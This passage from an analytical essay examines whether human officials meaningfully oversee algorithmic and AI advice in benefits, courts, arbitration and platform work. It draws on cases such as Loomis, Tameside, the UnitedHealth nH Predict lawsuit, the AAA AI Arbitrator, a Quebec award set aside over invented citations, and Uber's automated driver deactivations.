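The software appears to have distinguished higher risk from lower risk, although police relied on it in many cases where it was wrong. In late 2024, it classed about 85% of women with active cases as facing little risk. If the scores had carried no information, about 85% of the women killed should have come from the lower categories, compared with the 56% in the review. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and the categories may not match exactly.

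The 95% figure also does not measure how often officers noticed something that should have changed the score. In January 2025 the Spanish government announced that the software would no longer label any woman as facing no risk, and that police would have to enter more information. Both changes should improve the advice, but an officer who accepts every score will also accept the new version's mistakes.

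### Advice from language models

A risk score gives an official a number to compare with her own view, while a language model can write her a fluent memo containing the facts, the rule, the argument and the conclusion, which leaves her less to work out for herself. The evidence from bail scores may therefore understate how much such a memo influences her decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model on their bail cases. They estimated that if it had decided alone, it would have made more errors than the judge. Language models have improved greatly since that 2024 paper, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It also doesn't show how a judge would react to a model's written reasons.

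Whether judges who use AI still decide cases themselves is becoming a practical question in American courts. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges said they used at least one AI tool, and 30% said they used AI for legal research. New York's court system tells its judges that they may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgement. Williams found that New York's rules repeatedly rely on careful human review, although nobody has good evidence on how often these tools fail at legal work, how badly, or how likely a reviewer is to notice.

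Reviewers can catch some mistakes, such as an invented case or a misquoted statute, by checking a source. They cannot find an omission by reading the output, because nothing in the text shows what is missing. If the housing memo leaves out the claimant's second tenancy, its conclusion may be wrong even if its reasoning is flawless. The officer can discover the omission only by reading the file herself, which the memo was supposed to make unnecessary.

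Researchers have more evidence about people who consult chatbots in their private lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for signs that users were handing over judgements that depended on their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases were rare, but in some conversations users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the model's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

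The frequencies do not apply to officials deciding benefit claims, who differ from people seeking romantic advice. But users gave higher ratings than usual to the conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so a council survey showing that officers like the memos would reveal little about whether they still think for themselves.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on human oversight

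Many governments respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring a human to oversee each decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that do this. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others go further. Washington State, for instance, lets agencies use facial recognition for certain high-impact decisions only if the decisions receive "meaningful human review".

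Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies therefore make bad tools look acceptable. A legislature worried about a tool's mistakes requires an official to catch them, then permits the tool because the official is there. If she can't catch the mistakes, the public gets roughly the same errors as it would without her, but with legal approval. When an error causes a scandal, the agency and the supplier can blame her.

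Green does not want to ban government algorithms or let them run without people. He would move the main safeguard from the individual official to the institution, in two stages:

- Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision. It would also have to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
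- The agency would then publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed it and approved.

Later evidence complicates the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, and the earlier study in Allegheny County also counts against it. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial used their score well without following it mechanically, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges defer too much. None of this work directly rebuts Green, who wrote only that most research pointed the other way. Angelova and colleagues' findings support him, because judges who were free to overrule an algorithm regularly made worse decisions when they did, and so did not provide the quality control that legislators intended.

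The child protection trial weakens Green's view of how people use algorithms but strengthens his case for testing. Before the trial, nobody could have known that this county's teams would use the score well. Other places cannot assume the same result, because it may have depended on the team meetings and on information that the algorithm lacked. Green's proposal would require an agency to test whether its own staff use the score well.

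The proposal has drawbacks. A small council could not run a trial with thousands of cases, and if it had to wait for someone else's, its claimants would lose any benefit from a good tool in the meantime. A public vote of approval might depend more on a tool's popularity than on its accuracy. Approval before adoption is also weak evidence that oversight will still work two years later, when the supplier has updated the model and each officer has twice as many files. Green is right that agencies should have to prove that their human oversight works, but they would need to keep proving it after the launch.

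### How workplace pressure turns advice into a rule

An official may be able to spot a bad recommendation and still have good reasons to accept it. This kind of pressure is at issue in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, a large American health insurer whose Medicare Advantage plans provide government-funded health benefits to older people. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates what care patients will need after they leave hospital.

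The families of two deceased patients filed the case in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool to wrongly deny care and that it overrode physicians' decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, filed in August 2026, the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke a bargain. They say they paid premiums for a promised review of their claims and that UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for it. The original complaint also alleged that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the tool's projections.

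UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a company spokesperson calls it a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need. The spokesperson says that coverage depends on government criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

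As of August 2026, no court had decided who is right. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that Judge John Tunheim has let two claims go ahead, but that ruling does not establish that the allegations are true. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of what the plaintiffs wanted in six of seven categories. The documents include internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to certify a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients.

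The mechanism alleged at UnitedHealth would turn advice into a rule with rare exceptions, without anyone changing the software or the written policy. Suppose a tool forecasts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing home, and a manager expects reviewers to keep stays within a day of the forecast. A nurse who reads the notes thinks the patient needs 20 days. The policy lets her approve them, but doing so counts against her target. She may approve the longer stay for this patient and perhaps the next, but she may lose her job if she does it every week, so she learns to save her objections for extreme cases.

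In this situation, an employer could accurately say that its staff make every decision and the software is only a guide. An outsider would need to see the targets, the disciplinary records and the instructions to managers to know how much that statement meant. This is why the order to hand over documents in the UnitedHealth case matters so much.

Formal rules can create the same pressure openly. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff asked each person questions and chose from set answers, such as 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The algorithm was officially meant to support staff, but according to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, the rules made it difficult to change the category it produced. One person in three ended up in the third category,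 which had restricted access to employment programmes.

### What the law asks of the person who signs

American courts have addressed a judge's use of a risk score most directly in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis was convicted in Wisconsin of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, both charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision, citing his high risk scores from a commercial system called COMPAS. Loomis argued that this denied him due process, partly because the company kept its method secret and he could not check the scores.

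The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. A judge may consider a score alongside other evidence but may not treat it as the deciding factor, and must have independent reasons for the sentence. The court also required that judges receive a written warning about the system's possible weaknesses, including that it may wrongly label minority offenders as high risk more often than other offenders.

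These limits depend heavily on the judge's own account. The trial judge in *Loomis* had given other reasons for the sentence, and the higher court accepted that the score had not been decisive. But a judge who reads a high score first may find the rest of the file more alarming, and then sincerely cite the file as the reason for the sentence. The warning is also of limited practical use, because knowing that a score may be unreliable doesn't help a judge work out whether it is wrong about the defendant.

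English law puts more weight on what the decision-maker found out beforehand. The leading case, *Tameside*, began in the 1970s, when a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools and drop a plan to replace them with comprehensives. The council had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council was behaving unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the plan.

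Huq explains that Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so in Lord Diplock's view he had not adequately informed himself.

In December 2026 Huq argued that this duty to inquire should apply to AI advice. If AI materially influences a decision, officials should look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far they must go would depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. In the housing case, the council would have to check the claimant's tenancy, and it might also have to ask whether anyone had tested the model on people who had recently moved. A council whose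 officers followed the memo in nearly every case would need stronger evidence that the system was suitable and reliable than one whose officers used the memo to find documents.

Courts apply the duty leniently, using the same "no reasonable authority" standard as in other complaints about poor inquiries. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is enough. Huq reports Craig's view that the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, with closer scrutiny where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

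The difference would matter in a borderline case, for example if the council relied on the supplier's accuracy figures and these came from claimants in another city. Under the existing standard, a court might well say that a reasonable council could accept the figures, whereas Craig's approach would let it look harder at whether they applied to local people. Craig's approach suits housing benefit better, since a claimant who is wrongly refused can lose her home and has no means of testing the model herself. Huq's approach has the practical advantage that courts could adopt it without changing the threshold for intervention. However, Huq is proposing how judges should apply the duty, and no judgment he discusses has yet applied it to AI.

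The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, focuses on the reviewer's working conditions. In its guidance on meaningful human intervention, it says that a symbolic check is not enough and that an organisation should consider the reviewer, the design of the technology, the working process and how the organisation governs all of these. Time pressure or a confusing screen can therefore undermine a review even if the officer is competent and has full authority on paper. This approach is closer to the problem alleged in the UnitedHealth case than either *Loomis* or *Tameside*, because it considers what the employer has made easy or difficult.

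### Signs that an official still decides

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect and to misread. Suppose a model writes 1,000 housing memos and gets 20 wrong, and four officers each review all 1,000.

| Officer | Override rate | Wrong memos caught | Correct memos rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 |
| Rejects every fiftieth memo without reading any | 2% | Probably 0 or 1 of 20 | 19 or 20 of 980 |
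| Checks every file and makes no mistakes | 2% | 20 of 20 | 0 of 980 |
| Distrusts the model and rejects anything doubtful | 20% | 20 of 20 | 180 of 980 |

The second and third officers have the same override rate, but only one of them is reviewing anything. If the model had made no mistakes, the perfect officer would also have had a rate of 0%, like the one who signs everything. A low override rate alone therefore can't show whether an officer decides, and a high rate is only slightly more informative, as the bail judges' poor overrides show.

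Williams explains that measuring sound reliance requires separate rates for how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In Allegheny County, researchers learned which were wrong through an accidental fault. A council could instead plant errors in test memos and stop the resulting letters before they reached anyone. It could also hide the memo from officers in a random sample of real cases, as researchers did in Dane County, to learn how often officers would have reached the same answer on their own.

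Time per case limits what a review can include. An officer with 200 memos to approve in a working day of seven and a half hours has two minutes and fifteen seconds for each. She can't read a tenancy agreement, compare it with the memo and consider the rules in that time. But a short review can still be good. Child protection teams have only minutes to decide on each family, and in the trial they still made good use of their score. Time figures are more useful if the council compares them with how long the same officers take over similar claims without a memo.

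The council can also use computer logs to check whether the officer opened the evidence. If she sees only the memo, she can catch a mistake in its reasoning but not a tenancy it left out. The council should check whether she has access to the original documents, whether she uses them, and whether she can contact the claimant. Without that access, she has little basis for reaching a different result, though having it doesn't guarantee a good decision, since many of the bail judges used their extra information badly.

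The extra effort and risk of disagreeing is the hardest sign to measure, because much of it never appears on a screen. A council can count the clicks, written reasons and approvals it requires for accepting a memo and for rejecting one. It should also check whether rejections slow an officer's progress towards her targets, and what happened to colleagues who often rejected memos. Some extra effort may be tolerable, since the staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. A council could make the effort more equal by requiring a short written reason for every decision. It would then have to make sure officers didn't get the model to write the reasons.

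## Whether a machine may issue the ruling

If officers approve nearly every memo they receive, a council might prefer to stop requiring their signatures and let the software send out the refusals. The council would need legal authority to do this, because software holds no office. Legislatures have provided that authority for some benefit, visa and tax decisions, and the parties to a private dispute can provide some of it by contract. Courts have been more cautious, and their rules on AI generally require a judge to make the decision.

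### Statutes that adopt a computer's decision

In Australia, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make benefit decisions. The law treats each decision as the department head's own. The Migration Act 1958 has a similar clause that treats some computer-made visa decisions as the minister's. Lawyers call this *deeming* because the law deems the official to have made the decision, even if she never saw the case.

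A deeming clause avoids the difficulty in *Pintarich*, where two judges held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no official had reached a conclusion. A claimant refused by the program has a decision to appeal, just as if an officer had refused her. But the clause establishes only whose decision it is. Section 6A covers any purpose for which the department head may make decisions, which on its wording includes judging whether two people are a couple as well as adding up their income. The Migration Act at least allows the minister to substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant if the program was not working correctly.

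Britain has a similar clause in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which lets "a computer for whose operation [an] officer is responsible" make benefit decisions that belong to the Secretary of State. Housing benefit decisions belong to councils, so the council in the running example could not rely on this section. In 1998 a benefits computer applied formulas that a lawyer could check line by line. The word "computer" seems to cover language models too, although nobody can check them that way.

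Australia began to reconsider its clauses after Robodebt, a scheme that used computers to raise unlawful debts against benefit recipients. In 2023, a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025. Without such a framework, a person's safeguards depend on which statute the agency uses.

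Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, is narrower. An authority may fully automate a ruling only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An officer has *discretion* when the law lets her choose, for example, whether to let someone repay a debt in instalments. She has a *margin of assessment* when courts accept her evaluation within limits, as they do with exam marks.

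The test in section 35a does not depend on how hard a question is. Deciding whether two people live as a couple takes judgement, but the section does not exclude it, because a German court would normally examine the question in full and expect one right answer. The section bars machines from making choices that the law has given to officials, and leaves judges to correct mistakes in other rulings. A separate provision requires an authority that automates its rulings to consider any relevant facts a person reports that the automatic process would miss.

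German benefits law has a looser test. Under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, an authority may fully automate a ruling if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. Somebody therefore has to define in advance what makes a case unusual enough to need an official, and a claimant whose unusual case doesn't fit that definition will get an automatic ruling.

### An AI that drafts arbitration awards

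In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private person settle their dispute, and courts enforce that person's decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that has run such cases since 1926, launched an AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. It was first offered for two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses (AAA, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025), and it now also takes commercial disputes of the same kind. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

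The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* describe the process:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and any case that the parties had already agreed to bring to the AAA goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. The two sides exchange written arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each round. The AI summarises the material, and both sides can comment on the summaries.
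3. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If a party objects, for example because of bias, the AAA removes that arbitrator and the AI appoints another.
4. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, then analyses them and takes the arbitrator's feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it.

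A court can enter the signed award as a judgment. The arbitrator can afterwards correct clerical errors and miscalculations but cannot reconsider the claim.

Under the rules, both sides consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews and finalises. The AAA says on its web page that the AI does not decide cases on its own. The two statements are compatible, but the rules make it clearer that a party is agreeing to let software propose a result and a person then review it.

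The parties will find it hard to learn whether that review is careful. They never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so a builder who loses and suspects that the arbitrator signed without reading the file cannot compare the draft with the final version. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator to testify. The AI selects the person who will check its work, which is odd even if it does so neutrally. The AAA could answer some of these doubts by publishing how often arbitrators change the outcome of a draft.

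Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators may slip from reasoning about a case to validating a result afterwards. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an article on its website, replies that arbitrators will know they are part of an important experiment and will be "extra vigilant". That may well be true for the first few awards, but it is no evidence that arbitrators will still be vigilant after hundreds of them.

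Few results are available so far. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA advertises cases that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper, and Faegre Drinker, another firm, says savings figures of about that size come from early testing. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) projects 30 to 45 days to an award instead of 60 to 75, a much larger time saving than the AAA advertises.

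The rules suggest that a faster machine would save little time, because the parties' own steps take up most of the process. Parties who use every deadline take 40 business days to respond and exchange arguments, and more to comment on the summaries. The award is then due within five business days. None of the published figures measures whether the awards are right.

### How consent changes the question

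An arbitrator has power over a dispute only because the parties have agreed to it, and the AI Arbitrator likewise gets its authority from an agreement both parties signed. Two companies may settle an argument over an unpaid invoice by splitting the difference or tossing a coin, so it is hard to see why they may not use software to settle it.

Under the AAA's rules, the parties may also agree at the start that the award will be advisory, and then neither may cite it in another case. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) added a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to give a simulated decision to one party alone. The same analysis of an invoice can therefore serve as an opinion for one company or become a ruling that binds both companies once an arbitrator signs it.

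Consent does less to justify a machine ruling when people have few alternatives. A contractor who declines the AI Arbitrator can pay more for ordinary arbitration. A small subcontractor who needs the work may have little choice about signing a contract with an AI arbitration clause. The benefit claimant has even less choice, because she can't apply to a different council. Her agreement could not justify a machine ruling, so the authority for one would have to come from a statute.

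A case in Quebec concerned an arbitrator's own use of AI. His award in a dispute between ARIHQ, an association of residential care providers, and the public health agency Santé Québec cited legal sources that did not exist. The Superior Court of Quebec set the award aside on 22 April 2026. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

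The court did not ban arbitrators from using AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), it expressly said that an award may stand if the use of AI was minimal or secondary. In this case, invented sources formed the core of the reasoning. ARIHQ objected to a delegation after the fact. The same objection would be weaker against the AAA's system, because parties who use it agree to the delegation in advance. It would be strong again if the human arbitrator signed without reviewing anything, because the parties consented to a review.

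### Courts that keep AI as an assistant

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion limiting the use of AI in courts. AI may not replace a judge in deciding a case, however far the technology advances. Its output is for reference only, judges remain responsible for their judgments, and users may stop using an AI tool at any time. The opinion also encourages software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. Although the judge still formally decides the case, a judge who knows that the court's managers can see these warnings is under some pressure to conform.

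New York's courts adopted an interim policy in 2025 that binds every judge and court employee. As Williams explains, it treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may invent citations or analysis. The court system's technology division approves individual products, but approval means only that a product is technically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. The courts' advisory committee on AI tells judges to check any output independently before relying on it.

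New York lets judges delegate only the drafting, but drafting is difficult to separate from deciding. A judge who writes out the reasons for a ruling sometimes discovers that they don't work and changes the ruling. If software writes the reasons, she may never discover the problem. The Quebec arbitrator also used AI for drafting, and the court concluded that he had delegated part of the decision.

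Similarly, under the recitals of the EU AI Act, AI may support a judge's decision-making power but should not replace it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, and AI used in similar ways in arbitration.

These rules rest on different grounds. At an event reported by Harvard Law School, panellists agreed that language models should not be the final arbiter in a legal dispute, but the report says the tools are not ready to replace judges, "at least not yet". If readiness is the problem, better models will eventually solve it. The Chinese opinion applies at any level of technology, however accurate the models become.

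### Models and judges on the same cases

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested whether a language model decides like a judge. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials came from a real war crimes case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The AI model Claude wrote that summary, and the researchers lightly edited it.

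The experiment varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked.

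The size of the effect on judges is uncertain because the 31 judges were split across four versions, with about eight per version. In a later lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said the defendant's good or bad qualities influenced the judges "at the margins".

Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on the more ordinary problem of deciding which state's law applied after a car accident. Sixty-one federal judges had already answered the same problem in another study. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges.

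These results are good evidence that a model can find the governing rule in a well-prepared file and apply it regardless of who the parties are. That would be valuable in a benefits office, where a claimant's award should not depend on whether the officer likes her. The results are weaker evidence that a model could do a judge's job. The researchers had settled the facts and supplied the relevant law, but most benefit disputes begin with disagreement about what happened. The Bromley case depended on when a woman had moved and what her council knew, and nobody had summarized those facts for the tribunal.

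Agreement with precedent is also an imperfect measure of good judging. A judge sometimes has a sound reason to distinguish an earlier case or to think it was wrong, and she would lose marks for doing so on a test that counts compliance as success. The students' results could mean that experience teaches judges when a rule does not fit, or that it teaches them bad habits. According to a Washington Post comment quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the first experiment likewise shows either the fallibility of human judges or "their superior wisdom". To choose between these readings, researchers would need an independent standard for the right result. They could have experienced judges assess the rulings without knowing who or what had written them, though these judges might share their colleagues' habits.

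### The case for machine rulings

A late ruling can be almost as bad as none. Many people in the Bromley claimant's position would have given up before they won. Software that ruled within a day might have served her better than the human process did, even if it was somewhat less reliable, as long as a person could still correct its ruling.

Many people never get as far as a ruling. Williams cites research that found low-income Americans receive too little help for 92% of their civil legal problems. That figure measures legal help, and some of those problems would never need a judge, but it indicates how many disputes may go unresolved. The AAA article that predicts vigilant arbitrators also argues that courts are full of small, fairly simple cases, and that needing a human judge for each one is the obvious bottleneck.

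AI may be making people wait longer for rulings. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Williams reports a study of 1,600 American federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but the increase is large. If software lets far more people make claims and only people may rule on them, everyone waits longer. Government may also have fewer people to make the rulings. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI while the government was cutting its expert staff.

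The argument from cost is sound in principle, but the AI Arbitrator is a poor example of it. Its $2,500 fee is too high for someone trying to recover a $900 deposit. The fee includes the human arbitrator's pay, so a much cheaper service would probably have to reduce the human review that makes the current one acceptable.

Gorer worries about a two-tier system in which large disputes get careful human attention and small ones go to a machine. Someone who currently gets no ruling might reasonably prefer a machine's ruling to none. The danger is greater for people who have a human process now, because a government that has built a cheaper machine process may stop funding the human one.

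Consistency is a further advantage. Two claimants with the same facts should get the same answer. Human decisions often don't meet that standard, as the bail judges who gave weight to an out-of-state address show. A program can treat like cases alike if nobody changes the model or its instructions, but it can also repeat one mistake indefinitely.

Suppose 10,000 people claim housing benefit, and 400 of them have had two tenancies in the same month. Suppose also that officers make mistakes at random, while the program makes mistakes only on those 400 claims.

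| | Wrong rulings among all 10,000 | Wrong rulings among the 400 with two tenancies |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 500 (5%) | 20 (5%) |
| Program | 200 (2%) | 200 (50%) |

The program is much more accurate overall, but a claimant with two tenancies would be ten times as likely to get a wrong ruling as before. A council that looked only at the total would miss this and adopt the program. A consistent error is at least easier to find and fix than 500 scattered ones, if somebody compares results across groups. The council could also send those 400 cases to an officer.

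### Whether greater accuracy answers the objections

Critics say that software trained on old cases will fail on new ones. This is a claim about capability, so it can be tested by measuring accuracy on cases unlike the training data. Agreement with past awards would be the wrong measure. Gorer points out that if earlier arbitrators tended to favour certain contract clauses, the AI may reproduce the tendency. Copying that bias would then raise its score. Arbitration awards are often confidential, so outsiders may not be able to check for this.

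Al-Qarafi reserved judges' rulings for cases with no agreed right answer. The parties in these cases need a ruling because both answers are defensible and somebody has to choose one. A model that could perfectly predict which answer most judges would choose would be a very good adviser, but its prediction would not give anyone the right to impose that answer.

**Reasons that someone stands behind.** A model can write reasons, often more clearly than a busy officer, and more accurate models will invent fewer sources. But the Quebec case suggests that this would leave the underlying problem in place. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that the court rejected ARIHQ's argument about the 90-day notice period, holding that the clause was valid and that an arbitrator's legal error would not justify annulling an award anyway. The court annulled the award because of how the arbitrator had reached it.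 If every source had been genuine, he could have delegated just as much of the decision, and probably nobody would have noticed.

Caputo distinguishes two things people need to understand about a public decision, the reasons for it and who is responsible. AI could make the reasons clearer by turning a technical file into plain language. A deeming clause establishes who is responsible, at least formally, by naming an official. That official can defend a program's rulings if she knows what rule it applies and has evidence that it applies the rule correctly. She would find it much harder to defend a language model's finding that two people are a couple, because she would be relying on an explanation that may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Accuracy figures would justify her decision to use the system, but they would not explain why it ruled against these two people.

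In the war crimes experiment, sympathy influenced the judges but not the model. Whether this counts against the model depends on the case. Sympathy can help a judge notice that a rule is having a cruel effect, but it can also lead her to favour someone who resembles her. Defenders of machine rulings can fairly argue that mercy is unfair when it depends on how likeable someone is.

However, applying the rule and granting mercy can be separate jobs. In a case like Mr Pintarich's, a program could calculate the interest and leave any waiver to an official. This roughly matches German law, where section 35a excludes discretionary decisions from full automation. The arrangement would work badly if people had to know about the waiver and ask for it, because those in most trouble are often the least able to do so.

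More accurate software could help to find them, but it could not settle how lenient to be, because there is no correct amount to forgive. A council that forgives a debt gives up public money, and even a model that imitated the most humane judge in the country would be giving away money that belonged to other people.

Accuracy matters least to the objection that a machine lacks the authority to rule. The rent officer's figure has statutory force even if a surveyor's is better, and a poor program can issue valid rulings if a statute provides for them. Legislatures and contracting parties can therefore answer this objection, within limits. Germany's constitution, for example, entrusts judicial power to judges, so a clause like section 35a can authorise a benefits office to automate its rulings but could not do the same for a court.

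A grant of authority also has to identify what it covers. The Australian and British clauses refer to computer programs in general, so an agency can replace one model with another and keep its power to rule. Caputo proposes requiring a new legal process when an update amounts to amending the rule the system applies. Suppose a new version of the housing model starts to treat anyone who spends three nights a week at a claimant's flat as her partner. Even if it matched the tribunals' past decisions better than the old version did, the council would have changed the rule for thousands of people by installing an update. A minister making the same change by regulation would have to put it before Parliament.

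## Automated systems that act before anyone rules

A statute can give a program the power to make binding decisions, but software can change someone's life without it. A benefits system can withhold a payment, or an app can lock out a driver, before anyone has decided whether the person did anything wrong.

If an agency stops someone's payments before it has reached a conclusion, she can object only after the money is gone. She then has to find out what happened, work out whom to contact and prove something about her own life, all without the income she was relying on. The agency already has the result it wanted, so it has less reason to hurry. The Bromley claimant was in this position. Her council suspended her housing benefit about six weeks before it ruled on her entitlement.

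Acting first also distorts what an agency learns about its mistakes. When a system wrongly stops payments, some people will complain, but others will give up, and the agency may take their silence as a sign that the system was right.

Uber and the governments of South Africa and Australia all ran automated systems that acted before anyone had ruled. A regulator or court has since found against each of them, although Uber has said it will appeal and South Africa's appeal is still pending.

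### Uber's driver deactivations

Between 2018 and 2022, software at the ride-hailing company Uber monitored its European drivers' behavior and customer ratings, and temporarily suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, lists two of the triggers: taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Poor customer ratings could also lead to a suspension. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

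Software can record that a driver took a detour or cancelled an accepted trip, but not the reason, which may be a closed road or a flat tyre. Someone would have had to ask the driver, and the Dutch data protection authority found that nobody was involved before the account closed. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations.

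Drivers also could not easily correct mistakes afterwards. Newman reports in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations* (2026) that, according to a spokesman for the Dutch authority, Uber had explained too little for drivers to understand the deactivations and challenge them. For example, a driver who doesn't know which trip looked suspicious cannot explain that a road was closed.

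The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR, for breaking the law's rules on solely automated decisions. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the drivers that "from one moment to the next they no longer had any income".

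Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that a person always reviewed them before the company closed an account for good. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the regulator's finding about low ratings. The appeal will probably have to settle this factual dispute.

Uber's point about brief suspensions is reasonable, since losing an afternoon's fares is much less serious than losing a livelihood. But human review before a permanent closure doesn't help a driver during a temporary suspension. Uber also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That would make the fine about €6.5 million per driver, but the count of 126 covers a single year and excludes drivers Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud.

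Ravia and Hammer (2026) note in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* that Uber has since stopped the violations. The fine may deter other platforms, but it doesn't compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them, is preparing a class action for compensation, six years after the first complaint.

### South Africa's monthly grant checks

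South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly 8 million people. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks every month whether they still qualify.

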